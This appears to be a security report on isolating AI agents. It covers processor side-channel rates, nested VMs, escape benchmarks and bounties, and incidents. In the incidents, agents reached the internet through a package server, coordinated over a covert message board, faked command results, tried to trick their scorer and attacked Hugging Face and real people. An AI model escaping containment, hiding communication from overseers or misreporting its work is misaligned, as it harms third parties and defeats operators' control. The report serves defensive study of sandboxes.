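Two other attacks matter for agents' sandboxes, although neither crossed between VMs. One leaked a login token between customers' programs on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many small programs side by side without giving each its own VM. It leaked up to 12 bits per second, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026), and Cloudflare says it has since dealt with the problem. The other, Branch Target Reuse, is a new kind of Spectre attack on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. According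 to Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, it targets compilers that produce machine code while a program runs, such as those in web browsers and some programming languages. Coding agents routinely use such languages.

### What these rates can carry

Many encryption keys are 32 bytes long. At VMScape's rate of 32 bytes per second, leaking one takes one second, so finding the key must have taken nearly all of the attack's 18 minutes.

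Reading the key was also the quick part on Google Cloud. A whole attack took 14 hours on average, with about 11 spent locating the attack's starting point in the host's memory and nearly three spent finding the right VM and then the right program. The final step, reading the web server's key, took about 0.4 hours. This key was larger, with 256 bytes of secret data, so each byte took nearly six seconds, probably because so many readings were wrong and had to be repeated. A 32-byte key would take about three minutes at that pace.

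A large AI model is a very different target. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies a terabyte:

| Channel | Rate | 32-byte key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded, before correcting errors | 1 byte per second | 32 seconds | about 32,000 years |
| VMScape | 32 bytes per second | 1 second | about 990 years |
| Covert channel of 2017 | 45 kilobytes per second | under a millisecond | about 8 months |

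The method in the last row requires a cooperating program that can already read the model's weights, and a program with that access may have faster ways to send them out. Weights are also in graphics processor memory most of the time, and neither of the 2025 attacks reads that memory.

Slow channels still endanger the weights, because a stolen key might unlock the storage that holds them. The thief could then copy the terabyte over an ordinary network connection. Limiting the size of outgoing transfers would help against the copying but not against the theft of the key, which requires leaking only a few bytes. The key also has to leave the attacker's own VM before anyone outside can use it, so an agent with no outside connection may learn a secret but be unable to send it out.

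### What each defence restores

Side channels can let a guest read other guests' data, and covert channels can let guests communicate despite their isolation. Neither lets a guest change the host directly. But Hertogh and colleagues warn that reading the host's memory would make a separate memory error easier to exploit, so even the non-sensitive data that leaked on AWS could help an attacker.

| Defence | What it prevents | What remains | Cost |
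|---|---|---|---|
| Flushing caches or predictors | Learning from what the last program left on the core | Leaks between programs on the core at the same time | Up to 12.5% of network speed in Gupta's tests |
| Core scheduling | Strangers sharing a core at the same time | Leaks from the hypervisor, and through caches that several cores share | Less than turning off hyperthreading |
| Keeping guests' memory away from the hypervisor | Tricking the hypervisor into loading a guest's secrets | Leaks of the hypervisor's own data | Low |
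| A dedicated machine | All hardware leaks to and from other customers | Leaks between the customer's own VMs | Paying for the whole machine |

The first three do much to stop one guest from reading another's data but little to stop two guests from communicating, because guests on different cores can still signal to each other through a shared cache or the connection to memory. Only separate machines close those channels, and the operator has to put the right parties on separate machines. Hertogh and colleagues ran their experiments on dedicated machines, and one of their VMs could still read the key of another on the same machine. Two agents that must not be able to communicate each need their own machine.

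According to Root, encrypting a guest's memory also helps against VMScape. But *SKYFALL*, a 2026 attack on AMD processors, extracted data even from confidential VMs.

Keeping valuable secrets off any machine that runs untrusted agents may be the least burdensome protection. It works even against undiscovered flaws and doesn't slow the machine down.

### What nesting changes

In the beta-factor model, a processor flaw is a common cause, and adding an inner VM on the same processor leaves it in place.

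Nesting can also prevent the host's defences from separating agents. On the clouds that Hertogh and colleagues tested, core scheduling treated a VM as a single party and ran their VM's two virtual processors on one core at the same time. If an operator rents one VM and runs two agents in inner VMs, the host's hypervisor, L0, has no reason to keep the agents on different cores, since both belong to the same outer VM. The inner hypervisor, L1, would have to separate them, and it needs accurate information from L0 about which virtual processors share a core. With sibling sandboxes, L0 can separate the agents itself, provided the operator has configured it to treat them as mutually untrusted.

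Flushing has a similar gap. Linux applies its VMScape fix on a physical host but not when it runs as a guest because, according to the kernel's documentation, nested hypervisors "should already be" flushing the predictor to protect themselves from their own guests. An operator who runs agents in L2 therefore depends on L1 to flush the predictor.

According to the documentation, an ordinary program in a guest might use VMScape to attack its own guest's kernel through the hypervisor. A parent and sub-agent in the same guest rely on that kernel to keep them apart, so their separation also depends on the hypervisor.

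Repairs also have to reach every layer. For the Turin flaws, Google could protect its hosts, but customers who run a hypervisor inside a VM must patch their own kernels. A patched kernel can turn on its defences only after the VM receives updated information about the processor. To get that information, the customer has to stop the VM completely and start it again, not just restart the operating system. An agent whose session lasts for days could therefore keep running without the defences after its operator installs the patch.

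## Trials in which AI agents and paid researchers attacked sandboxes

Trials can document some of the failed escape attempts that are missing from the public record. In 2026, researchers told AI agents to escape from sandboxes, and companies offered prizes to people who could do the same. Agents easily escaped from badly configured containers, and they escaped from an ordinary VM within hours. Firecracker's microVMs resisted attacks better, although a researcher working with an AI model found a serious flaw in the Linux kernel they run on.

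### Containers inside a VM

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that test whether a model can get out of a container. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each task contains a weakness that was already public. Some are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container access to the service that manages all the containers. Others are old flaws in the kernel, runc or Kubernetes. One expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, and two more checked the ratings. A security professional would need less than ten minutes for a level 1 task and an hour or two for a level 5 task.

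To succeed, a model must read a line of text, called the flag, from a file outside the container. It is told that it is in a container and must escape, but not which weakness the task contains. It has administrator rights inside the container in most tasks, and it can run any command. Nobody watches for attacks. In the first round, each model made five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt.

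The container runs inside a VM, and the flag is in the VM's file system. A model that escapes the container is therefore still in a sandbox, instead of on the machine running the test. The VM also lets the team install old kernels with known flaws without exposing the real machine to them.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the strongest models in the first round. Both succeeded in 40% of their attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Since their overall rates were about 50%, they must have succeeded in practically every attempt at levels 1 and 2, which cover the most common configuration mistakes. Two months later, the team tested newer models with a much larger budget:

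| Model | Tokens per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

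The last four percentages are calculated from the failure counts that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming 90 attempts per model. (Elsewhere they also give 56% for Claude Opus 4.5.) Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failures the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model's own attack had crashed it.

The newer models had a token budget 40 times as large, which probably explains part of the improvement. In the first round, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many of the attempts in that round cost about a dollar.

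The scores also depend on whether a model keeps trying. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but its refusals and early stops could explain much of the gap between its score and GPT-5's. That would not reassure an operator much, because a model that refuses to attack a sandbox when asked might still attack one if escaping helped it reach some other goal.

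During development, the models also found four routes that the team had not intended. In two cases, a model logged in to the VM over the network with default credentials that the VM software's makers publish. The team disabled password logins and replaced the default key. Neither login depended on a weakness in the container, and the people who had left the default credentials in place were specialists building a test of isolation.

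Every task in the benchmark includes a vulnerability or misconfiguration. Marchand and colleagues did not test a patched and carefully configured container for comparison, so the scores don't measure how often a model would escape from one. The results are also weak evidence about the security of the surrounding VM. The paper reports no escape from the VM in more than 800 attempts, but a model needed only the flag to complete its task, and attacks on the hypervisor were outside the test. The results support the paper's advice to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also fit the guidance it cites from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which calls for a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

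### An ordinary VM against a hacking model

In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) tested the kind of VM that a developer might use to confine an agent. Dinaburg's employer, the security company Trail of Bits, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for exploit development and advanced security research. The VM ran under KVM and QEMU on Dinaburg's own Linux computer, and the agent had to read a flag on the host. After each success, Dinaburg updated the host and let the agent try again.

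| Host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12, kernel not up to date | Januscape | Host crashed after about an hour |
| Kernel updated | Two flaws in a library that gives VMs network access | Escape |
| QEMU and the library rebuilt from the latest source code | Three zero-days and one kernel flaw | Escape |

Dinaburg counts all three as escapes, but a fairer count is two escapes and a crash, because the Januscape attack only crashed the host. Dinaburg is sure the agent would have made it work with more revision, and that may be right. Marchand and colleagues would have scored it as a failure, because in real use a crash ends the agent's session and draws attention. The crash suggests that the host had nesting switched on, which Januscape normally requires.

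Software updates made escape harder but didn't prevent it. The agent's second attack used one flaw that Debian had not yet patched and another that the library's developers had fixed without marking it as a security problem. Even after Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU with only the features the VM needed, the agent found new flaws and combined them into what Dinaburg calls a reliable escape. It could work for about 12 hours with very little guidance, dropping failed approaches and starting new ones. Dinaburg mainly had to restart the computer when the agent froze it.

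In one failed attempt, the agent found a print server on the host that it could reach over the network and that had a known, unpatched flaw. AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may do, blocked the attack. Because AppArmor is unrelated to virtual machines, this is a small piece of evidence for putting a different kind of protection behind a hypervisor.

The trial was easier than a real escape because Dinaburg started the agent on the host and gave it a remote login to the VM, expecting its attacks to crash the VM. An agent inside the VM would have lost its session in such a crash. It would also have had to work out which software the host was running, whereas this agent may have been able to check directly. Dinaburg accepted the risk that the agent would cheat, reasoning that someone could inspect the final attack afterwards.

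Dinaburg had also turned off the host's protections against processor leaks. The agent noticed and tried to read the host's memory through such leaks, but the readings were too unreliable to use, so the missing protections probably didn't decide the outcome.

The larger weakness is that this was one agent on one computer. Dinaburg's account includes no comparison with a weaker model or with a human expert given the same time, and no repeated runs. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the result was due to the model's skill and how much to an old Linux distribution that receives fixes slowly, although the zero-days were in recent code. Still, a single success is enough to refute the assumption that an ordinary VM will hold any agent.

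Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Dinaburg's explanation that an off-the-shelf VM has "simply too much attack surface", and that even running one with a display adds more. Many of the publicly known escapes did come through simulated displays and other conveniences.

### The same agent against Firecracker

Dinaburg also had the agent attack Firecracker. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*, this was the only environment the agent failed to escape. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It credits Firecracker with "some containment" and adds that vulnerabilities remained. Both accounts could be right if the agent found weaknesses but couldn't turn them into an escape.

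The result is plausible because Firecracker replaces QEMU, so the agent couldn't have exploited flaws in QEMU's code. It could attack only Firecracker, which is a smaller program, and the host's kernel.

But one failed attempt is very weak statistical evidence. An agent with a 60% chance of escaping in each run would still fail 4 times out of 10 on average. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single failure rules out only success rates above 95%. According to SC Media, Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker-style isolation, restricted access to the VM and rapid patching. The trial supports this advice mainly by showing how the alternative failed.

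### Prizes for breaking hypervisors

Unlike a trial with one agent, a prize can attract many attackers with different skills. Google's kvmCTF programme pays for attacks on KVM. *Dirty Frag*, a forum post that promotes a sandbox vendor, puts the reward for an escape from guest to host at $250,000. According to the post, only one such escape had been publicly demonstrated.

If that count was right in May 2026, it was soon out of date. ITScape became public in June and Zapscape in August, each with a demonstration. The Zapscape flaw had been in the software since 2008, so a large prize that few people have won doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure.

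At the Pwn2Own contest, researchers attack widely used products for cash, and the organisers report the flaws to the manufacturers. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists ESXi and Microsoft's SharePoint among the targets for the final day.

Security Point Break (2026) gives the contest's totals for 2025 and 2026:

| Pwn2Own Berlin | Zero-days | Paid out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 29 | $1,078,750 | about $37,000 |
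| 2026 | 47 | $1,298,250 | about $28,000 |

The total covers everything from operating systems to business software, and the average depends on which targets people chose, so these figures don't show that software became a quarter easier to break in a year. In 2026, payouts averaged about $49,000 per zero-day on the final day and $23,000 on the first two days. At the low end, Hyunwoo Kim, the researcher behind ITScape, earned $5,000 for using two flaws to gain higher privileges on a Red Hat Linux workstation.

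Contests also select for attacks that researchers can prepare in advance and perform on the day. A manufacturer learns from a successful attack that its product had at least one such flaw, but not how many teams spent months on the same target and gave up, because those teams have nothing to enter.

### Vercel's challenge

Vercel, a cloud company, sells sandboxes in which customers run code written by AI agents. From 18 August to 1 September 2026, it invited researchers to break them. It set aside up to $1 million and offered up to $50,000 per report, with the top rate for flaws that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data (Vercel, 2026). It paid only for flaws demonstrated live.

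Vercel's sandboxes, like those in SandboxEscapeBench, run a container inside a VM, in this case a Firecracker microVM. Vercel doesn't regard the container as a security boundary and paid nothing for escaping it. It assumed that hostile code would already control the whole guest. Researchers could win money by reaching the host, by reaching or crashing another customer's sandbox, or by getting past the firewall that limits where a sandbox may connect.

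Vercel's chief technology officer had already used an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the company's sandbox. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a VM to test its ideas, and wrote a fuzzer.

Yibelo's *PwnEscape* reports that Vercel's final tally had one finding rated Critical, the most serious category. Yibelo's company, pwn.ai, had found the underlying flaw within three days of starting. The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, was in the host Linux kernel's networking code, which has to process packets from guests. Developers fixed it by adding a missing check on those packets.

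The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo showed a guest on Vercel's live service could keep reading the host's memory, about 32 bytes at a time. Yibelo crashed the host and gained administrator control of it only on test machines set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge showed they had read a customer's files, secrets or application data. There were no reports of real attacks.

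The full escape was a laboratory result, and the faulty code belonged to neither KVM nor Firecracker, but early coverage blurred these distinctions. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, calling it a KVM flaw. Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Russian for "From a guest VM straight to root"), reported that Vercel had confirmed a full escape, and contrasted it with a similar test that Firecracker had withstood a month earlier.

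Because of where the flaw was, a guest could have read the host's memory even if Firecracker's own code had been perfect. Choosing a different hypervisor might not have helped, since Yibelo got the full escape to work with many others too. Common-cause failures like this matter to anyone stacking layers, because two hypervisors that run on Linux may share the networking code even if different companies wrote them in different languages.

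Yibelo told The Hacker News that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, was the "primary reasoning engine" behind the discovery, while people directed the investigation and checked the results on real systems. According to The Stack, Rauch hoped the challenge would show what frontier models can and cannot do. It couldn't settle that, because it rewarded teams of people and models without measuring what each contributed. It did show that a small company with a commercially available model could find a critical flaw under a sandbox that Yibelo considered hardened beyond normal industry standards.

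The challenge also covered the firewall, and Yibelo found a separate way around that. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR, a security company, had found another. A flaw in the network filter could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations without attacking the VM. If AIR found the flaw after the challenge closed, the paid attackers had missed it in two weeks of trying.

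### What each kind of trial can establish

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, so it is the best of these methods for comparing attackers and tracking their progress. It is a poor measure of how secure a sandbox is. Marchand and colleagues chose which weaknesses to put in theirs, and a success rate of 50% would have been higher with an easier set and lower with a harder one.

Dinaburg's trial could uncover flaws that nobody had planted. It showed that an agent can escape from an ordinary VM, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents would escape from VMs in general. The same agent attacked the same computer all three times and could build on what it had learned, so the three results are not independent.

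A bounty can also uncover unknown flaws, and its attackers are more varied. But neither a bounty nor the public record of escapes includes a count of attempts, so Vercel's single critical finding could reflect a strong sandbox or little effort to break it.

A model that fails a task five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Each first-round model failed all 25 of its attempts at levels 4 and 5, which would put the limit at about 11% if the tasks were equally hard. That limit applied only to the models tested, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every one of those tasks within months of the benchmark's release. A sandbox's failure rate depends on the attacker as well as the sandbox, so an operator can't measure it once and rely on it.

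None of these trials measured the chance that an agent that breaches the inner layer will also breach the outer one, which is what matters most for nesting. SandboxEscapeBench stops once the model is out of the container. Vercel let researchers start with full control of the guest, and Dinaburg's agent also had free use of the guest from the start. A trial could measure this chance by starting agents inside the container, ending on the real host, and counting how many got through each layer.

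### Whether a price measures the wall

Security engineers sometimes judge a sandbox by the price of an escape instead of the success rate of attacks. They reason that a sandbox whose escape is worth $250,000 must be much stronger than one whose escape is worth $5,000. A price can account for unknown flaws, but the sums in these programmes are what the organisers chose to offer, not what the work costs.

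The amount of a claimed prize is a rough upper limit on what the work seemed worth to the person who claimed it, but the true cost can be far lower. Firerun repeats a report that Vercel paid $50,000 for PwnEscape, and Yibelo's team found the flaw in three days, although turning it into a full escape took longer.

We can infer even less from an unclaimed prize. A researcher who sees one chance in five of winning $50,000 can reasonably spend only about $10,000 worth of time trying, so the prize could go unclaimed even if an escape would cost $20,000 to develop. Someone may also have a working escape and prefer to keep it, as the developers of the ESXi toolkit seem to have done.

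Attackers' actual spending is a better measure, and AI makes it easier to record. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a run in which the company's agents found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at roughly $1,280 per flaw and notes that the agents built a working exploit for each. That cost per flaw is about a quarter of what Kim earned at Pwn2Own in May for a similar result on Linux.

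These flaws let an ordinary program gain administrator rights on the machine it runs on. They are not VM escapes, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of escaping a microVM. It is worrying for containers because they share the host's kernel, although a given container's restrictions may block many of the flaws. The figure also leaves out staff time and is an average over 948 flaws. OpenAI generated patches for all of them, and once those are in place, the next flaw may cost more to find.

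Even an accurate price would mean something different for an agent than for a criminal. A criminal compares the cost of an attack with the likely profit and often chooses an easier victim. An agent trying to escape spends its operator's tokens and needn't expect any profit, so a high price stops it only if the budget runs out. A spending limit is therefore a form of containment. If finding an escape takes tens of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens, an agent with a $50 budget is unlikely to find one.

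That protection applies to finding a flaw, and using one that somebody else has found can take much less work. Marchand and colleagues reran some of their tasks after telling the models which weakness to look for. GPT-5 hardly improved overall, but Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, and it needed far fewer tokens. Dinaburg's agent also began with flaws that other people had found. An operator who relies on a small budget therefore also has to install fixes quickly, before an agent can escape by looking up a known flaw.

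## Incidents in which agents left a sandbox by a permitted path

Researchers told the agents in SandboxEscapeBench and in Dinaburg's trial to break out. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on other tasks got onto the internet without being told to and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They got out mainly through a service that OpenAI had deliberately connected to their sandboxes.

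### What the sandboxes should have blocked

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

Each agent worked in a container, which ran inside a VM. According to OpenAI's August technical report, separate controls governed the network, and the agents had no direct internet access. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal package server running JFrog's Artifactory, which downloads software packages and keeps copies. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described this setup as a "highly isolated environment".

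Many companies use a package server so that sandboxed machines can install software without direct internet access. The server itself needs an internet connection to fetch new packages. The agents couldn't reach the internet directly, but they could send requests to this server, which was connected to it.

OpenAI also meant the agents to work separately. It trains models to cooperate through an official tool, which these agents did not have.

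### Which boundaries failed

On 8 July, agents exploited a zero-day in Artifactory to reach the public internet through the server's own connection. Artifactory was what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer rights can trick into using its rights for them.

The next day, an agent escaped its container and gained administrator rights in the surrounding VM. A second agent did the same that night, then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went back and got out through Artifactory, the package server other agents had used to reach the internet a day earlier.

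Between 11 and 13 July, agents attacked Hugging Face using further zero-days and login details that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. They worked partly from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running in a container. The agents took over that container, but Modal says its platform and isolation held.

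On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to attack OpenAI itself. They escaped from a container running Artifactory, took over the host machine and then gained control of a whole cluster.

| Boundary | What happened |
|---|---|
| Block on direct internet connections | Held |
| Package server | Failed repeatedly from May |
| Separation between agents | Failed from May, at first without any software flaw |
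| Container around an agent | Failed on 9 July for at least two agents |
| Container around the package server | Failed on 19 July |
| Hypervisor | No breach reported |
| Modal's isolation between customers | Held, according to Modal |

In the attack of 19 July, the agents crossed the boundary between a container and the kernel it shares with its host. OpenAI's timeline calls this "actual host kernel exploitation". The host was a machine in a managed cloud service, and such machines are usually rented VMs, so the phrase probably does not refer to a hypervisor breach. OpenAI does not report a breach of any hypervisor.

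The agents may not have needed to attack the hypervisor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the cluster involved "supported our virtual machine environments". An administrator of such a cluster can often start, stop and reconfigure its workloads with ordinary commands, so a hypervisor offers little protection against someone who controls the system that manages it.

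### How long detection took

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. On 26 May, agents in a training run reached the internet through Artifactory, and around that time an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and explore the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

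On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on it, so they took it offline. They also removed a password that many sandboxes shared, blocked the routes they knew about and switched to a fresh copy of the server. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, 11 days later and 54 days after the first known internet access. Hugging Face had cut the attackers off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

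Even on the last day, responders were slower than the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, after the agents had taken over the machine running Artifactory at 15:59. Staff had noticed trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed. An extra layer that only delayed the agents might therefore not have helped.

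### Agents that found each other

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents shared a message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

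The message board began with an agent whose task was impossible. The agent found that it could create folders in Artifactory's store of downloaded packages, and that many other agents were using the same server. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Impossible tasks were probably common. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored their work, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how that program worked. They misunderstood it, so the effort did not improve their scores.

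An agent could post a message using only the permissions it needed to install software. METR understands that Artifactory's makers did not design it to hide one user's activity from another. In Lampson's terms, the folders were a storage channel. OpenAI had removed the shared password and wiped an earlier board two days before this one appeared, but the new board worked without a password.

Making the server read-only might not have been enough either. Some agents had already communicated by requesting web pages with made-up names, which the server recorded where other agents could see them. To close this channel, an operator would have to give each agent its own package store, or fill a shared one in advance and make sure agents' requests never change it.

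The channel was slow compared with the hardware covert channels researchers have measured. METR counted 972,978 entries carrying pieces of files, and the two it reproduces hold about 135 bytes each. If those are typical, the agents moved roughly 130 megabytes in five days, or 300 bytes per second. That was enough to share working attack code and organise hundreds of agents.

Sharing also undermined other protections. One agent published code for getting out of the container into the VM. At least 96 transcripts show agents faking the results of their own commands, and METR says they had to leave the container first to do this. Dozens of agents therefore probably left the container, though OpenAI's report describes only two doing so. A spending limit on each agent also protects less if a thousand agents can pool what they learn.

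Fresh sandboxes don't solve this problem if the shared service keeps its contents. Some of the agents' containers crashed and restarted from an earlier state, but their messages stayed on the board. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator rights.

Limiting guests to permitted paths therefore isolates sibling sandboxes less than it suggests, because agents can use a permitted path for a purpose nobody permitted, as these agents did. A hypervisor can keep two guests out of each other's memory, but it cannot detect that a folder's name is a message, so the separation between siblings also depends on the services they share.

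For METR's investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They expect it made errors they did not catch. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly solid, because a simple text search for the board's address found 1,196 transcripts. The figure of 700 attackers probably depends more on the model's judgement. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the events of 19 July.

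### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI moved all work in this research system into microVMs, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and cut off access to Artifactory, which it later removed. It now requires VM-based sandboxes for high-risk code and applies separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. It is also isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

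OpenAI also expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. Serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false should pause the work. According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging but not a fair test, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

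The microVMs address the container escapes, but the network changes matter more for preventing a repeat because the agents had reached the internet without escaping a container.

### An approved server that passes data on

In October 2026, after the summer's challenge, the security company AIR reported a flaw in Vercel's firewall that also involved a permitted connection. Vercel customers can limit a sandbox to a list of approved servers. AIR found that the way servers handle digital certificates could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and send it data from the sandbox.

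The sandbox never contacts the attacker, so all the traffic passing through its filter is permitted. The approved server is another confused deputy, like Artifactory. A list of allowed destinations controls where the sandbox sends data, but not where the server then sends it. This flaw is narrower than the one at OpenAI because AIR demonstrated a way to leak data, not general internet access.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the problem. AIR had seen no sign that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out. Vercel can't repair every server that its customers might approve, so customers are safest if they approve few servers and keep secrets out of the sandbox.

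### Host programs that trust an agent's files

An agent can also escape a sandbox through the work it is allowed to do. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways out of the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. These sandboxes run on a developer's computer and let the agent change files only in the project folder.

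In four of the seven cases, the agent wrote a file in that folder, which it was allowed to do. A program outside the sandbox, such as a code editor extension, then carried out the instructions in the file. Project folders have long contained settings that control how other programs build or test the code, and those programs are designed on the assumption that a person wrote the settings.

Another case depended on a list of safe commands that approved each command by name, without checking what that particular use of it would do. In a further case, agents could reach Docker's control service, which runs outside the sandbox and has more power than the agent. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* slightly overstates the pattern, because the remaining case involved a weakness in the sandbox's own rules. The rules blocked only what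 was on a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete.

The makers fixed five of the flaws. Google gave the two in Antigravity a lower rating because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious project. That reasoning makes sense for an outside attacker, but it is less reassuring if the agent itself is trying to get out, since it already has permission to write the files.

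Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that watches for this kind of handover, so they benefit if the problem seems widespread. Still, the same mistake appeared in products from more than one company, and the companies accepted most of the reports.

Moving the agent into a VM would not necessarily help. If the VM shares the project folder with an editor on the host, the editor will read the same file and run the same instructions. The VMware escapes of 2007 and 2008 required a bug in the shared-folder code, but this escape would work even if that code had no bugs. It is safer to run the editor and its extensions inside the VM too, so that a malicious file can take over only programs in the guest. Even then, people will eventually run the agent's code outside the VM, so what Lampson called a legitimate channel stays open.

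### Similar incidents elsewhere

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident in the same month, in which the sandbox worked as intended. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise inside VMs, with internet access that the institute had deliberately allowed. In 10 runs, agents went beyond their task and took actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

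In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no attempt to break out of the VMs, but the agents had little reason to try. AISI staff stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

Separate agents communicated here too, through GitHub, a site for sharing code. One left public notes there, and later agents found the notes and reused the accounts it had set up. The agents had no common package server, so removing Artifactory would not have stopped them from communicating. Agents with internet access can leave messages for each other on any public website that accepts posts.

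AISI also refers to recent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, but gives no details of Anthropic's and mentions none at Meta. This is too little information to compare how often such incidents happen at different companies.

### Breaking a wall and using a door

People use "escape" for two kinds of failure. In the first, an agent breaks the isolation by making a hypervisor or kernel do something it is meant to prevent, as in the escapes from QEMU and KVM. In the second, the agent leaves by a permitted path, such as a connection, folder or service that the operator provided. A permitted path may still require an exploit. OpenAI's agents needed a zero-day to get from Artifactory to the internet, while the message board and AISI's open connection required no exploit.

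Escapes through a hypervisor bug and exits by a permitted path need different fixes. Updating KVM can fix a use-after-free in the hypervisor, which a strict firewall would leave in place, but it won't stop a package server from fetching whatever an agent requests.

These incidents resulted partly from how the sandboxes were configured. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same password and left a known kernel flaw unpatched, and AISI chose to allow internet access. Nobody has reported a hypervisor breach in any of these cases, so we can't use them to estimate how likely one is.

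These incidents are also poor evidence that hypervisors are strong. In one message that METR reproduces, a leading agent suggests splitting a list of simulated devices with another agent and says it already has the source code. That looks like a search for flaws in the hypervisor, although METR presents it as part of the agents' work on faking command results. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that the search succeeded, but the agents had an easier way out and may not have searched for long.

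The argument fails as a defence of the whole sandbox. The zero-days in Artifactory were mistakes in JFrog's software, not in OpenAI's settings. OpenAI's agents were already inside VMs, and no one has reported that they escaped those VMs, yet they still reached the internet, organised themselves and broke into another company. A stronger hypervisor would not have changed that. Running Artifactory in a separate VM might have helped on 19 July, because the kernel flaw would then have given the agents control of only that server's VM.

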